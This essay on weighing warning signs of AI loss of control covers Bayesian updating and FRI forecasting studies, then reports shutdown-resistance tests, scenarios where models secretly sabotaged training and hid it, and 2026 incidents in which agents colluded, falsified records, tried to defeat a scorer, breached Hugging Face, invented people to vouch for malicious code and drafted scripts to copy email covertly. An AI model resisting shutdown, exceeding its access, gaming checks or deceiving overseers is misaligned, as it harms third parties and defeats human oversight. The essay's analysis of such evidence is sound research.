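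People misjudge the strength of evidence even when it isn't vivid. Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people signals of varying reliability about which of two equally likely states was true. People read too much into signals that were right less than 60% of the time, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and too little into signals that were right more than two-thirds of the time. The shutdown test is like a signal that is right 54% of the time, and persistent concealment is like one that is right 94% of the time. If the finding carries over, people will overreact to the shutdown test and underreact to the concealment, which is a good reason to write the ratios down before the event.

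The pattern may well carry over to loss of control, because the researchers also found it in markets where real money was at stake. They studied over 5 million transactions on a sports betting market and over 4 million daily prices of stock index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news meant little, then too little as the outcome approached. However, bets on a football match are settled within hours, so people can learn from their mistakes, and nobody gets that practice with loss of control.

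### Expecting to be more worried later

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described another mistake in his May 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Each time a company releases a better model, people try it, are impressed, and become much more worried about AI. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them. But anyone who expects, on average, to be more worried later should be more worried now, so people who had expected models to get this good should have been worried already.

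His example was GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today has to be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 10% today because a model she hasn't seen yet doesn't frighten her, her beliefs are inconsistent, and somebody could in principle make money by betting against her.

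Under this argument, the direction of a change can still be predictable. The official can be 81.5% sure that the shutdown test will raise her estimate, because the rise would be tiny and the less likely fall would be large. But the larger a rise would be, the less likely she can expect it to be. If her estimate is *p* and there is a probability *r* that it will rise to *x* times its current value, that outcome contributes *r* × *x* × *p* to the average of her future estimates. The average has to equal *p*, so *r* can't be more than 1/*x*. She can't think it more than 50% likely that her estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

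This gives users of a warning list a simple check. An official who puts the risk at 0.1% and would act at 5% should expect at most a 2% chance of ever having reason to act. If she reads the list and thinks a few entries will probably happen and would together take her past 5%, her 0.1% is already too low.

Carlsmith failed this check himself. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. These figures implied a risk of about 8% if such systems arrived. He later realised that he would be much more scared than 8% suggested when facing such a system, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

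The argument shows that two beliefs conflict, but not which one to change. Carlsmith's own counterexample is a person with a phobia of flying who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. She should plan to ignore her future fear, not adopt it today. Carlsmith trusts his future self on AI because he will have more data by then, and because he thinks some dangers are hard to take in from a distance.

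One of Heuer's own examples supports Carlsmith here, although Heuer's warning about vividness seems to count against the claim, since an event is most vivid when it has just happened. Twenty years after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to cancer, all doctors knew the statistics, but those whose speciality had more to do with the lungs were less likely to smoke. Radiologists who looked at lung X-rays every day smoked least. The vivid experience made them behave more sensibly, because the statistics had already established the danger. For AI, no such statistics exist to show whether a shocked observer is finally seeing the risk or just panicking, so she has to go back to the likelihood ratio and ask how surprising the event was.

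An estimate of a risk can also reasonably rise as the risk gets closer. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is going down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers. They begin with an 8% chance of dying. If they reach the place where a sign would have said "no waterfall" and find no sign, the chance rises to 10%. They could foresee that this might happen, but 8% was still the right estimate at the start. The example justifies a rise of two percentage points, but not a jump to 50%.

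Very small probabilities are also hard to hold to this standard. Someone asked for the chance that a potato will be the next president might say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40 a moment later, with no new evidence and without ever having thought carefully about how her estimate might change. Carlsmith concludes that people whose old numbers were silly should say "oops" and move to better ones, rather than let the standard stop them. That seems right, but it also lets anyone who violates the standard claim that the old number was never serious. Writing down the reasoning along with the number makes that excuse harder to use.

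Augenblick and colleagues use the same logic to test for overreaction without knowing what the right beliefs were. They square each change in an estimate, add up the squares, and compare the total with the fall in uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). For somebody who updates correctly, the two should be equal on average. An official who goes from 10% to 20% and back again, twice, has a total movement of 0.04 but has not reduced her uncertainty. That can happen by chance on one question, but if it happens across a whole list of questions, she is probably reacting to noise.

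### Where the probabilities come from

With no past case of bounded or strict loss of control to count from, the official has to estimate both halves of the likelihood ratio. The easier half is the probability of an event when control is sound. This is a false-alarm rate, and developers can measure it by running the concealment test on simple, well-understood models and counting how often it reports something that isn't there. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, they would need about 150 independent runs without a false alarm.

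The effort is worthwhile because the result depends heavily on how likely the event is when control is sound. If persistent concealment had a 10% chance of appearing in that case, instead of 2%, its likelihood ratio would be 3 and the official's estimate would be 25%. If the chance were 0.5%, the ratio would be 60 and her estimate would be 87%.

The probability of an event when control *is* failing is harder to estimate. A developer could deliberately train a model to hide something and count how often the test finds it, but a model that accidentally learned to hide things might hide them differently. Beyond such experiments, the official has to rely on judgement, including forecasts from people who have forecast well before.

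Published research is of limited help here. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. For each study they asked whether it measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. None did well on the last question. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, so the official can't put it into Bayes' rule. The studies also tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and realistic experiments on the most dangerous properties may be too risky to run.

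Uuk and colleagues chose the studies partly for their influence, so they expect striking positive results to be over-represented. They argue that this makes their cautious verdict more convincing, since they judged the evidence only "weakly plausible" even with a favourable selection. For a warning list, though, the selection is a problem. Suppose 20 teams each run the concealment test once, independently, and publish only positive results. If control is sound and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, there is a 33% chance that at least one team will get a positive result. If control is failing, at least one positive result is almost certain. "Somebody has published a case of persistent concealment" therefore has a ratio of about 3, compared with 15 for the same finding in a single planned test. A list that includes such an event should record how many teams looked for it.

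Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasts of rare or unprecedented events in human society aren't reliable enough to base policy on. They complain that "speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification", though they accept that governments can't always wait for concrete evidence of an existential risk. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that past data don't solve this problem. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but those deaths involve today's technology, not the future technology people are worried about.

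Much of this is true of the starting estimate. No experiment will show whether the official should begin at 10% or at 0.1%, and nobody should present her 62.5% as a measurement. The likelihood ratio is easier to defend, because people who disagree about the risk can still agree on how strong a piece of evidence is. A sceptic who starts at 1% and a pessimist who starts at 50% can both accept a ratio of 15 for persistent concealment. They would end up at 13% and 94%, but they would have agreed in advance that persistent concealment matters and that the shutdown test hardly does.

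Judging warning signs without numbers still involves guesswork. Anyone who calls an event a warning sign is already assuming that it is more likely if control is failing than if it isn't. Heuer spent months arguing with a colleague about whether an important source was genuine or under hostile control. When he finally asked for a number, the colleague said there was at least a 51% chance that the source was under hostile control. Heuer had meant that there was at least a 51% chance that the source was genuine, so they had agreed all along that they didn't know.

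A list should give each ratio as a range, with a reason for each end. If reasonable people's guesses for an entry run from below 1 to above 1, they don't know whether the event would be good or bad news, and it shouldn't be listed as a reason to change anyone's beliefs.

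## Ranking events by how much forecasters expect to learn

An event with a large likelihood ratio can still be a poor choice for a warning list if it is unlikely to happen. Suppose the official adds a third event to her list of two, a public announcement by a developer that it has lost control of one of its models. She puts the chance of an announcement in the coming year at 1 in 1,000 if control is failing, since the developer might not know or might keep quiet, and at 1 in 100,000 if control is sound. The likelihood ratio is 100, so an announcement would raise her estimate from 10% to 92%. But the year will almost certainly pass without one, leaving her estimate at 10%.

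### Value of information

Value of information is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer to a question, given how likely each answer is. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), calculate it by first working out how far each answer would move her. If her estimate is now *p* and would become *q*, they measure the distance with a formula called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

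> D = *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

They then weight each distance by the probability of that answer:

> value of information = P(event) × D if it happens + P(no event) × D if it doesn't

Persistent concealment has a 4.8% chance and would raise the official's estimate from 10% to 62.5%, a distance of 0.817. If it doesn't happen, her estimate falls to 7.4%, a distance of 0.004. The value of information is 0.048 × 0.817 + 0.952 × 0.004, or about 0.043.

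That number is hard to interpret by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the most she could expect to learn, which is what she would learn from an oracle that told her for certain whether control is failing. That maximum is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), or 0.325 for someone at 10%. Concealment therefore scores 13.3% of the maximum. Dividing also lets them compare people who start with very different probabilities. Someone who puts a risk at 17% can expect to learn about 26 times as much from the oracle as someone who puts it at 0.25% and is already nearly certain.

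| Event | Chance in the coming year | Likelihood ratio | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown in a staged test | 81.5% | 1.19 | 2.7% |
| Concealment that survives retraining | 4.8% | 15 | 13.3% |
| Public announcement of lost control | 0.01% | 100 | 0.06% |

The announcement has by far the highest likelihood ratio but scores only about a fortieth as much as the shutdown test. Concealment is also unlikely, but it would appear in 30% of the cases where control is failing, compared with 0.1% for the announcement. An unlikely event is worth including if it would occur in a good share of those cases. About 86% of the shutdown test's value comes from the possibility that the model accepts shutdown.

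The score has a serious limitation for decision-makers because it counts learning even when that learning wouldn't change what they do. Suppose the official takes a precaution whenever her estimate is above 5%. At 10% she is already taking it, and she will continue whether or not she sees concealment, since her estimate will be 62.5% if she does and 7.4% if she doesn't. The shutdown test could change her decision, because her estimate would fall to 2.7% if the model accepted shutdown. If the precaution were expensive enough to have a threshold of 20%, seeing concealment could make her adopt it, but the shutdown test could not. The ranking is therefore a good way to choose entries that inform people, but entries meant to trigger action also need checking against the threshold. The announcement might still belong among the triggers, since it takes almost no effort to watch for and somebody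 should have a plan for it.

### How FRI tested the method

McCaslin and colleagues used the measure to look for early signs that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. This is a much narrower outcome than loss of control, so their scores don't transfer directly to a list of loss-of-control indicators.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers ran a study that began with 24 interviews, 21 with experts on AI and existential risk and three with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In about an hour, each interviewee estimated the risk of extinction and then named events that would change the estimate a lot, usually one for each of three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The events were supposed to be at least 10% likely, but interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable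 ones. When the researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, they sometimes dropped a condition to make an event more likely.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. They later answered 13 of them more carefully, with instructions to spend about 20 minutes on each, and also answered ten popular questions from forecasting platforms. Interview questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones with similar dates (p = .025, so a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 40 times). For later dates, the interview questions were 11 times as informative, but that gap could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

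The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. People on forecasting platforms pick questions because they find them interesting, such as whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster, and not for what the answers would show about extinction. The researchers also used the superforecasters' one-minute answers to help choose which interview questions to keep. Still, the result is useful to anyone tempted to build a warning list from the AI questions that already attract the most attention.

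The table lists the superforecasters' top five events, followed by three that a separate group of 11 experts rated highly. Each expert answered only a few questions, so each expert score comes from four to six people.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI systems kill over a million people within a year without any human intending it, and experts later judge that the world has barely reduced the risk of a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
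| By 2030, AI systems keep a substantial share of a country's people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, or certain housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning at least doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it displays power-seeking behaviour | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, most of an expert panel thinks an extinction-level pathogen will be possible within 70 years, and at least 30% think it could cost under $5 million | 1.37% | 0.18% |
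| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and, in the judgement of safety researchers, aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2070, spending on AI computing is high, experts find alignment difficult, and politicians pay little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| Before 2040, a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour expert examination | 0.14% | 4.19% |

One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% in the second row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their original 0.1% therefore came from scenarios in which the event occurs (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the event scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven scores average about 0.5%. The top score of 6.34% also depends on one person's strong opinion.

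McCaslin and colleagues kept the extreme answers because one outlier among eight people may represent a real faction. That is a fair reason to keep an event as a candidate, but it makes the order of the table very unreliable. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two questions. The superforecasters' scores were also inconsistent over time. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their one-minute scores and their considered scores two months later was only 0.03. They all scored the revenue question zero in the quick round, but it had the second-highest average of the 2030 questions in the considered round.

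Seven of the superforecasters also estimated the risk for every combination of four high-scoring events: the million deaths, the exclusion from money and voting, the power-seeking system and the cheap pathogen. They would multiply their current estimate by 10.7 if all four happened and by 0.3 if none did. In the earlier surveys, where they considered each event separately, the average multipliers were 23.2, 13.4, 2.4 and 1.9, which multiply to about 1,400. Outliers inflate those averages, but we should also expect such a gap when events overlap. If AI has already killed a million people, somebody has probably tried to shut down a power-seeking system.

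### Events that move one camp and not the other

On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The two groups also expected to learn from different events. The experts' two highest-scoring events concern whether anyone has aligned AI systems with human intentions. The examination question, which came third, was one of the popular platform questions, so the interview method's advantage might have been smaller if the researchers had asked the experts to compare the full sets.

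The experts also expected to learn much more from later events. Their average score was 5.9% for the questions due between 2050 and 2070 and 0.63% for those due by 2030, a difference that remains when any one person or question is left out (p = .043). If the experts are right, most of the evidence that would change their minds will arrive decades from now, and some of it may come too late to serve as early warning.

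The two groups disagreed about whether, by 2030, a leading developer's AI system would behave deceptively, as established by an investigation, an expert panel or the developer's own report. The experts thought this 66% likely and, because they already expected it, would multiply their risk estimate by only 1.1 if it happened. The superforecasters thought it 32% likely and would multiply theirs by 3.2.

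An event can even move the groups in opposite directions. If nobody has built a capable, aligned system by 2070, the experts would multiply their estimate of the risk by 1.5 and the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned human-level AI probably has no human-level AI at all, and so faces less risk from it. Anyone who counts "no aligned system yet" as a bad sign on a warning list is implicitly siding with the experts.

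In a separate project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find events that would bring such people's views closer together. It put 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in discussion with 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

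The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

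One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned participants largely expected the capability, so they would learn more from its absence, because several years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

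Conservation of expected evidence helps explain why the figure is so low. Averaged over the possible answers, each camp's updated estimate should equal its current one. If both camps gave the event the same probability, the average gap between them would therefore stay the same too. An event can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is, and these two camps agreed about a good deal of the future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, so no event before 2030 is likely to settle their disagreement.

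A harmful event can also change the risk it reveals. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why a warning shot should make extinction more likely, given that it might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that the kind of warning shot seemed to matter. The experts would be more worried if AI systems kept people from voting or using their bank accounts. But the concerned participants in the other project would be *less* worried after a series of warning shots that killed many people or did great damage, mainly because they expected a strong reaction. For an event like that, the list should give separate estimates of what it shows about AI systems and how people will respond, because readers couldn't recover either from a single number.

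Of the 13 questions that both groups rated, only three were in the top half for both: the exclusion from money and voting, the power-seeking system, and high spending with little political attention. These three look like the best starting points for a list that people in both camps will use. A longer list could add events that matter mainly to one camp, provided that each is labeled with that camp.

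### The questions after the events of 2026

The power-seeking question has come closest to a positive answer. It will resolve positively if an AI system that cost at least $5 million does at least one of seven things by 2050 and its developers then try to disable or destroy it, either voluntarily or because a regulator forces them to. The seven things include hacking, spreading copies of itself, taking over a bank account and manipulating people into acting for it, all "autonomously".

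The agents that broke into Hugging Face certainly hacked, and the UN panel's judgement that their goal was misaligned suggests that they did so autonomously. An OpenAI model capable of this almost certainly cost more than $5 million. It is less clear whether the shutdown condition was met. The question should resolve positively if ending the agents' sessions counts as disabling "an AI system", but not if the developer must disable the underlying model. The wording allows either reading, though the stricter one seems closer to what the expert had in mind, which was a conflict serious enough to force a shutdown.

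The wording also requires only that the shutdown come after the behaviour, not that the behaviour cause it, so a company that retires an old model for being slow could satisfy the question if the model once hacked something. The versions on the public platforms fix this by using the words "due to". The community forecast on Metaculus' version, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*, was 70% in October 2024, from only 12 forecasters. Manifold's market on the same question was at 66% in May 2025. The superforecasters had said 38% and the experts 54%. All of these figures predate the breach.

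The autonomous-replication question depends on a finding by METR or a similar evaluator, so an incident alone can't settle it. Breaking into a company's computers is also different from setting up copies there and keeping them running while people try to remove them. Still, the breach makes a positive answer before 2030 look more likely.

The deception question may have resolved before anyone forecast it. It can be satisfied by a leading developer publicly reporting that its own state-of-the-art system behaved deceptively. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had lied to the CAPTCHA worker, four months before the superforecasters put the probability at 32%. They presumably had something more serious in mind. If so, their threefold increase in risk applies to that more serious event, not the one in the question.

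Exclusion from money and voting, as most people would picture it, looks much further off. But one of the question's conditions is that AI systems keep 1% of a country's people from a non-trivial part of their money for a year. McCaslin and colleagues note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over suspected financial crime. If each belonged to a different person, that is more than 1% of the population. A fraud detector that stayed under human control could therefore satisfy the question if the freezes lasted long enough. The probability on Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was 34% in March 2025.

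The top-scoring question is harder to track because its public version has changed. In the version Metaculus opened in 2024, forecasters assume the deaths have happened and predict only whether governments will respond adequately. Their 69% cannot replace the superforecasters' 6%, which was for the deaths and a poor response both happening.

If the Hugging Face breach counted as a positive answer to the power-seeking question, the average multipliers imply that the superforecasters should raise their estimates from 0.25% to about 0.6% and the experts from 17% to about 24%. No one has tested whether they would. McCaslin and colleagues proposed surveying participants again once questions begin to resolve in 2030, and a ruling on the breach would be a reason to start sooner. The little evidence so far is not encouraging, because two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates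 between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, even though they still treated all four of their high-scoring events as unresolved. The researchers could not tell whether the news or the exercise itself had changed their minds.

Public prediction markets don't fill the gap. A Manifold market gives separate odds of extinction by 2100 with and without each warning event. In May 2026, the odds were 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking system and 13% if they don't, and 13% if deep-learning revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't. The first pair implies an overall risk of at least 13% and the second a risk of at most 13%, so they are consistent only if the shutdown is impossible and the revenue growth is certain. Hardly anyone has traded in this market, so nobody has had much reason to correct the odds.

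More recently, METR (2025) ran a pilot study on forecasting what would happen if AI sped up AI research, partly because people who accept the same capability measurements still disagree about what they imply. This is a more practical target for a warning list than extinction by 2100, because forecasters could find out within a few years whether they were right. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover two years or less, and that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts. Many of their forecasters at first contradicted themselves, for example by giving extinction together with a warning event a higher probability than extinction overall. Anyone who uses this method to rank a list should check for that error first, then ask the same people again a couple of months later and drop any distinction between entries that doesn't appear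 both times.

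## Judging misbehaviour in tests and incidents in real systems

Most of the behaviours on warning lists have now occurred, either in a staged test or on a real company's computers. To judge how diagnostic these behaviours are, it is easiest to start with staged tests, because researchers can repeat them with one thing changed.

### Shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the user told them to comply with shutdown requests,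 the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when the user said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time.

A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why models do this (*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*). They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

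| What the user told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| Solve the problems, and comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Solve the problems (the shutdown message comes only after the work is finished) | 100% |

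With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the problems or save its progress. The team concluded that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority, and that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. The team didn't rule out a mild preference for staying switched on.

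One commenter on the post argued that the team had explained away the worrying part. In this commenter's view, a model that works out that it can't finish its task if it's switched off is reasoning in just the way people fear from more capable systems, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. Another replied that avoiding one shutdown to finish one task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation. A test built on a few maths problems can't settle their disagreement, which is about what will happen when tasks get longer and shortcuts more valuable.

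Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophic risk from Palisade's results. The models weren't doing anything harmful, the results came from one study of one task, most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in DeepMind's version. The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because he leaves out how o3 and GPT-5 behaved before anyone told them to comply.

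For a warning list, the instructions a model was given matter more than how often it resisted overall. Resistance under vague instructions is so common that we learn almost nothing from it, which is why the official gave it an 80% chance even if control is sound. Resistance under clear instructions is much rarer. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true rate in that test is below 0.3%. If a model that was slipping out of control resisted in only 3% of runs, it would still be at least ten times as likely to resist as a model like Gemini.

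Grok 4's 2% rate under the strongest instruction may therefore be more informative than the 88% to 95% that made the study famous. But remaining confusion could also explain the 2%, because DeepMind found Palisade's wording less clear than its own and didn't test its own wording on Grok 4.

### Newer staged results

Researchers have since found misbehaviour in newer models, often by making the scenarios more elaborate. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from two University of California campuses, in which researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All seven acted to protect the other model, and the methods the researchers described included deception and disabling shutdown mechanisms. This is alarming, but because every model did it, the result doesn't distinguish between them.

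*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found bigger differences between models. In one scenario, the model is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team is about to train another model in a way that the agent has objected to. The project leader has overruled the agent and restricted where it can post. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, and a separate model classified what happened.

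Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run, it secretly made the training change ineffective, let the job finish as if the change had worked, and posted a routine report. It admitted this when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action in one run, and the other ten models hid none in their 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

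Twenty runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Gemini's 11 cases are compatible with a true rate from about a third to three-quarters, and a model with no cases in 20 runs could still do it as often as about one time in seven. Lynch and colleagues also looked for scenarios that would produce failures, and refined this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models might fail equally often in a scenario refined against them. The work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme and its worst result concerns a competitor's model, so an independent replication would be useful.

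Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test affected how often it hid its interference. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, but it may also treat the scenario as a puzzle. DeepMind saw signs of the latter in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning often raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown was the real challenge.

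A staged scenario can show that a model is able to do something and will do it under at least one set of conditions. By changing those conditions, researchers can also learn what makes the behaviour more or less likely. But they can't infer from these scenarios how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use, because they chose the conditions to produce it.

Good results on a well-known scenario are also hard to interpret. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid shutdown. Lynch and colleagues say Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Later models may behave better in general, or they may have learned to handle this kind of story. Good results on a scenario the developer has never seen would be better evidence of general improvement.

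### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

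ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But they had inferred from the paper describing the test that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained by cheating, and they spent days trying to defeat this check. OpenAI hadn't set one up, so the agents could have submitted their strings and passed.

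About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR sampled 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and had an AI system classify their reasons, allowing more than one per agent. The system classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents.

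Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using credentials it had no right to.

An agent that goes too far to pass a test is easy to explain without supposing that it has goals of its own. The agents that deliberately risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others are harder to explain. METR offers two milder explanations. One is that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, according to one of its researchers. The other is that many of the agents that took the risk expected the scorer to fail them anyway. METR couldn't test the first explanation because the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen. We therefore don't know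 whether the agents had a habit of helping other agents at the expense of their assigned tasks. This is the most important open question about the incident, because such a habit would be much closer to a goal that nobody assigned.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. About 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified records of what an agent had done. All the examples METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description.

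Fooling a scorer is hard to separate from fooling people, because people at OpenAI would have relied on the scores. METR also had to use agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often interpreted the transcripts too charitably. They also couldn't rule out falsification good enough to leave no trace. Not finding serious concealment is therefore reassuring, but less so than if people had read every transcript.

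The behaviour had also returned after OpenAI removed the means for it. OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected messages between agents to May. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased their messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. A new message board was running by the end of 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such warning signs. Erasing messages is very different from training agents not to send them, so the behaviour's return doesn't show that it can survive retraining.

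### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models reached real systems from tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet, according to the Hindustan Times. In one, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data and deleted records at a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's. In another, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort, then read a user's personal information on someone else's system. In a third, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off. In the fourth, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

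These cases all caused real harm or could have, but they differ as evidence about the models. A model that attacks a real company because its name matches the target's may be treating the attack as what the tester wanted, in which case the failure is the tester's. The model's behaviour once it has good evidence that the target is real is more informative. The internal research model did eventually back off, which is some evidence in its favour. A list entry that records only "a model broke into a real company" would leave out whether the model had such evidence and how it responded.

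The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking test, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions online. That figure comes from Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military uses of AI that summarises the institute's August report. The Hindustan Times counts 19 actions in all, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's human maintainer refused. When the institute noticed unusual data transfers, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm outside the test.

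Inventing people is an attempt to deceive a human, and METR had rarely seen such attempts in the Hugging Face transcripts. But the same test also provided some of the year's best evidence that control was working, because the agents stopped when the institute shut them down.

In October and November, both developers disclosed cases that are harder to attribute to hacking tests. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and bypassed restrictions to reach data they weren't supposed to have. The company said the effects were minimal, but several of the cases came from regular use of agents. It also said alignment training "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own".

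On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The agent had just lost its working record of the conversation and task in a context reset. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training its models to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads).

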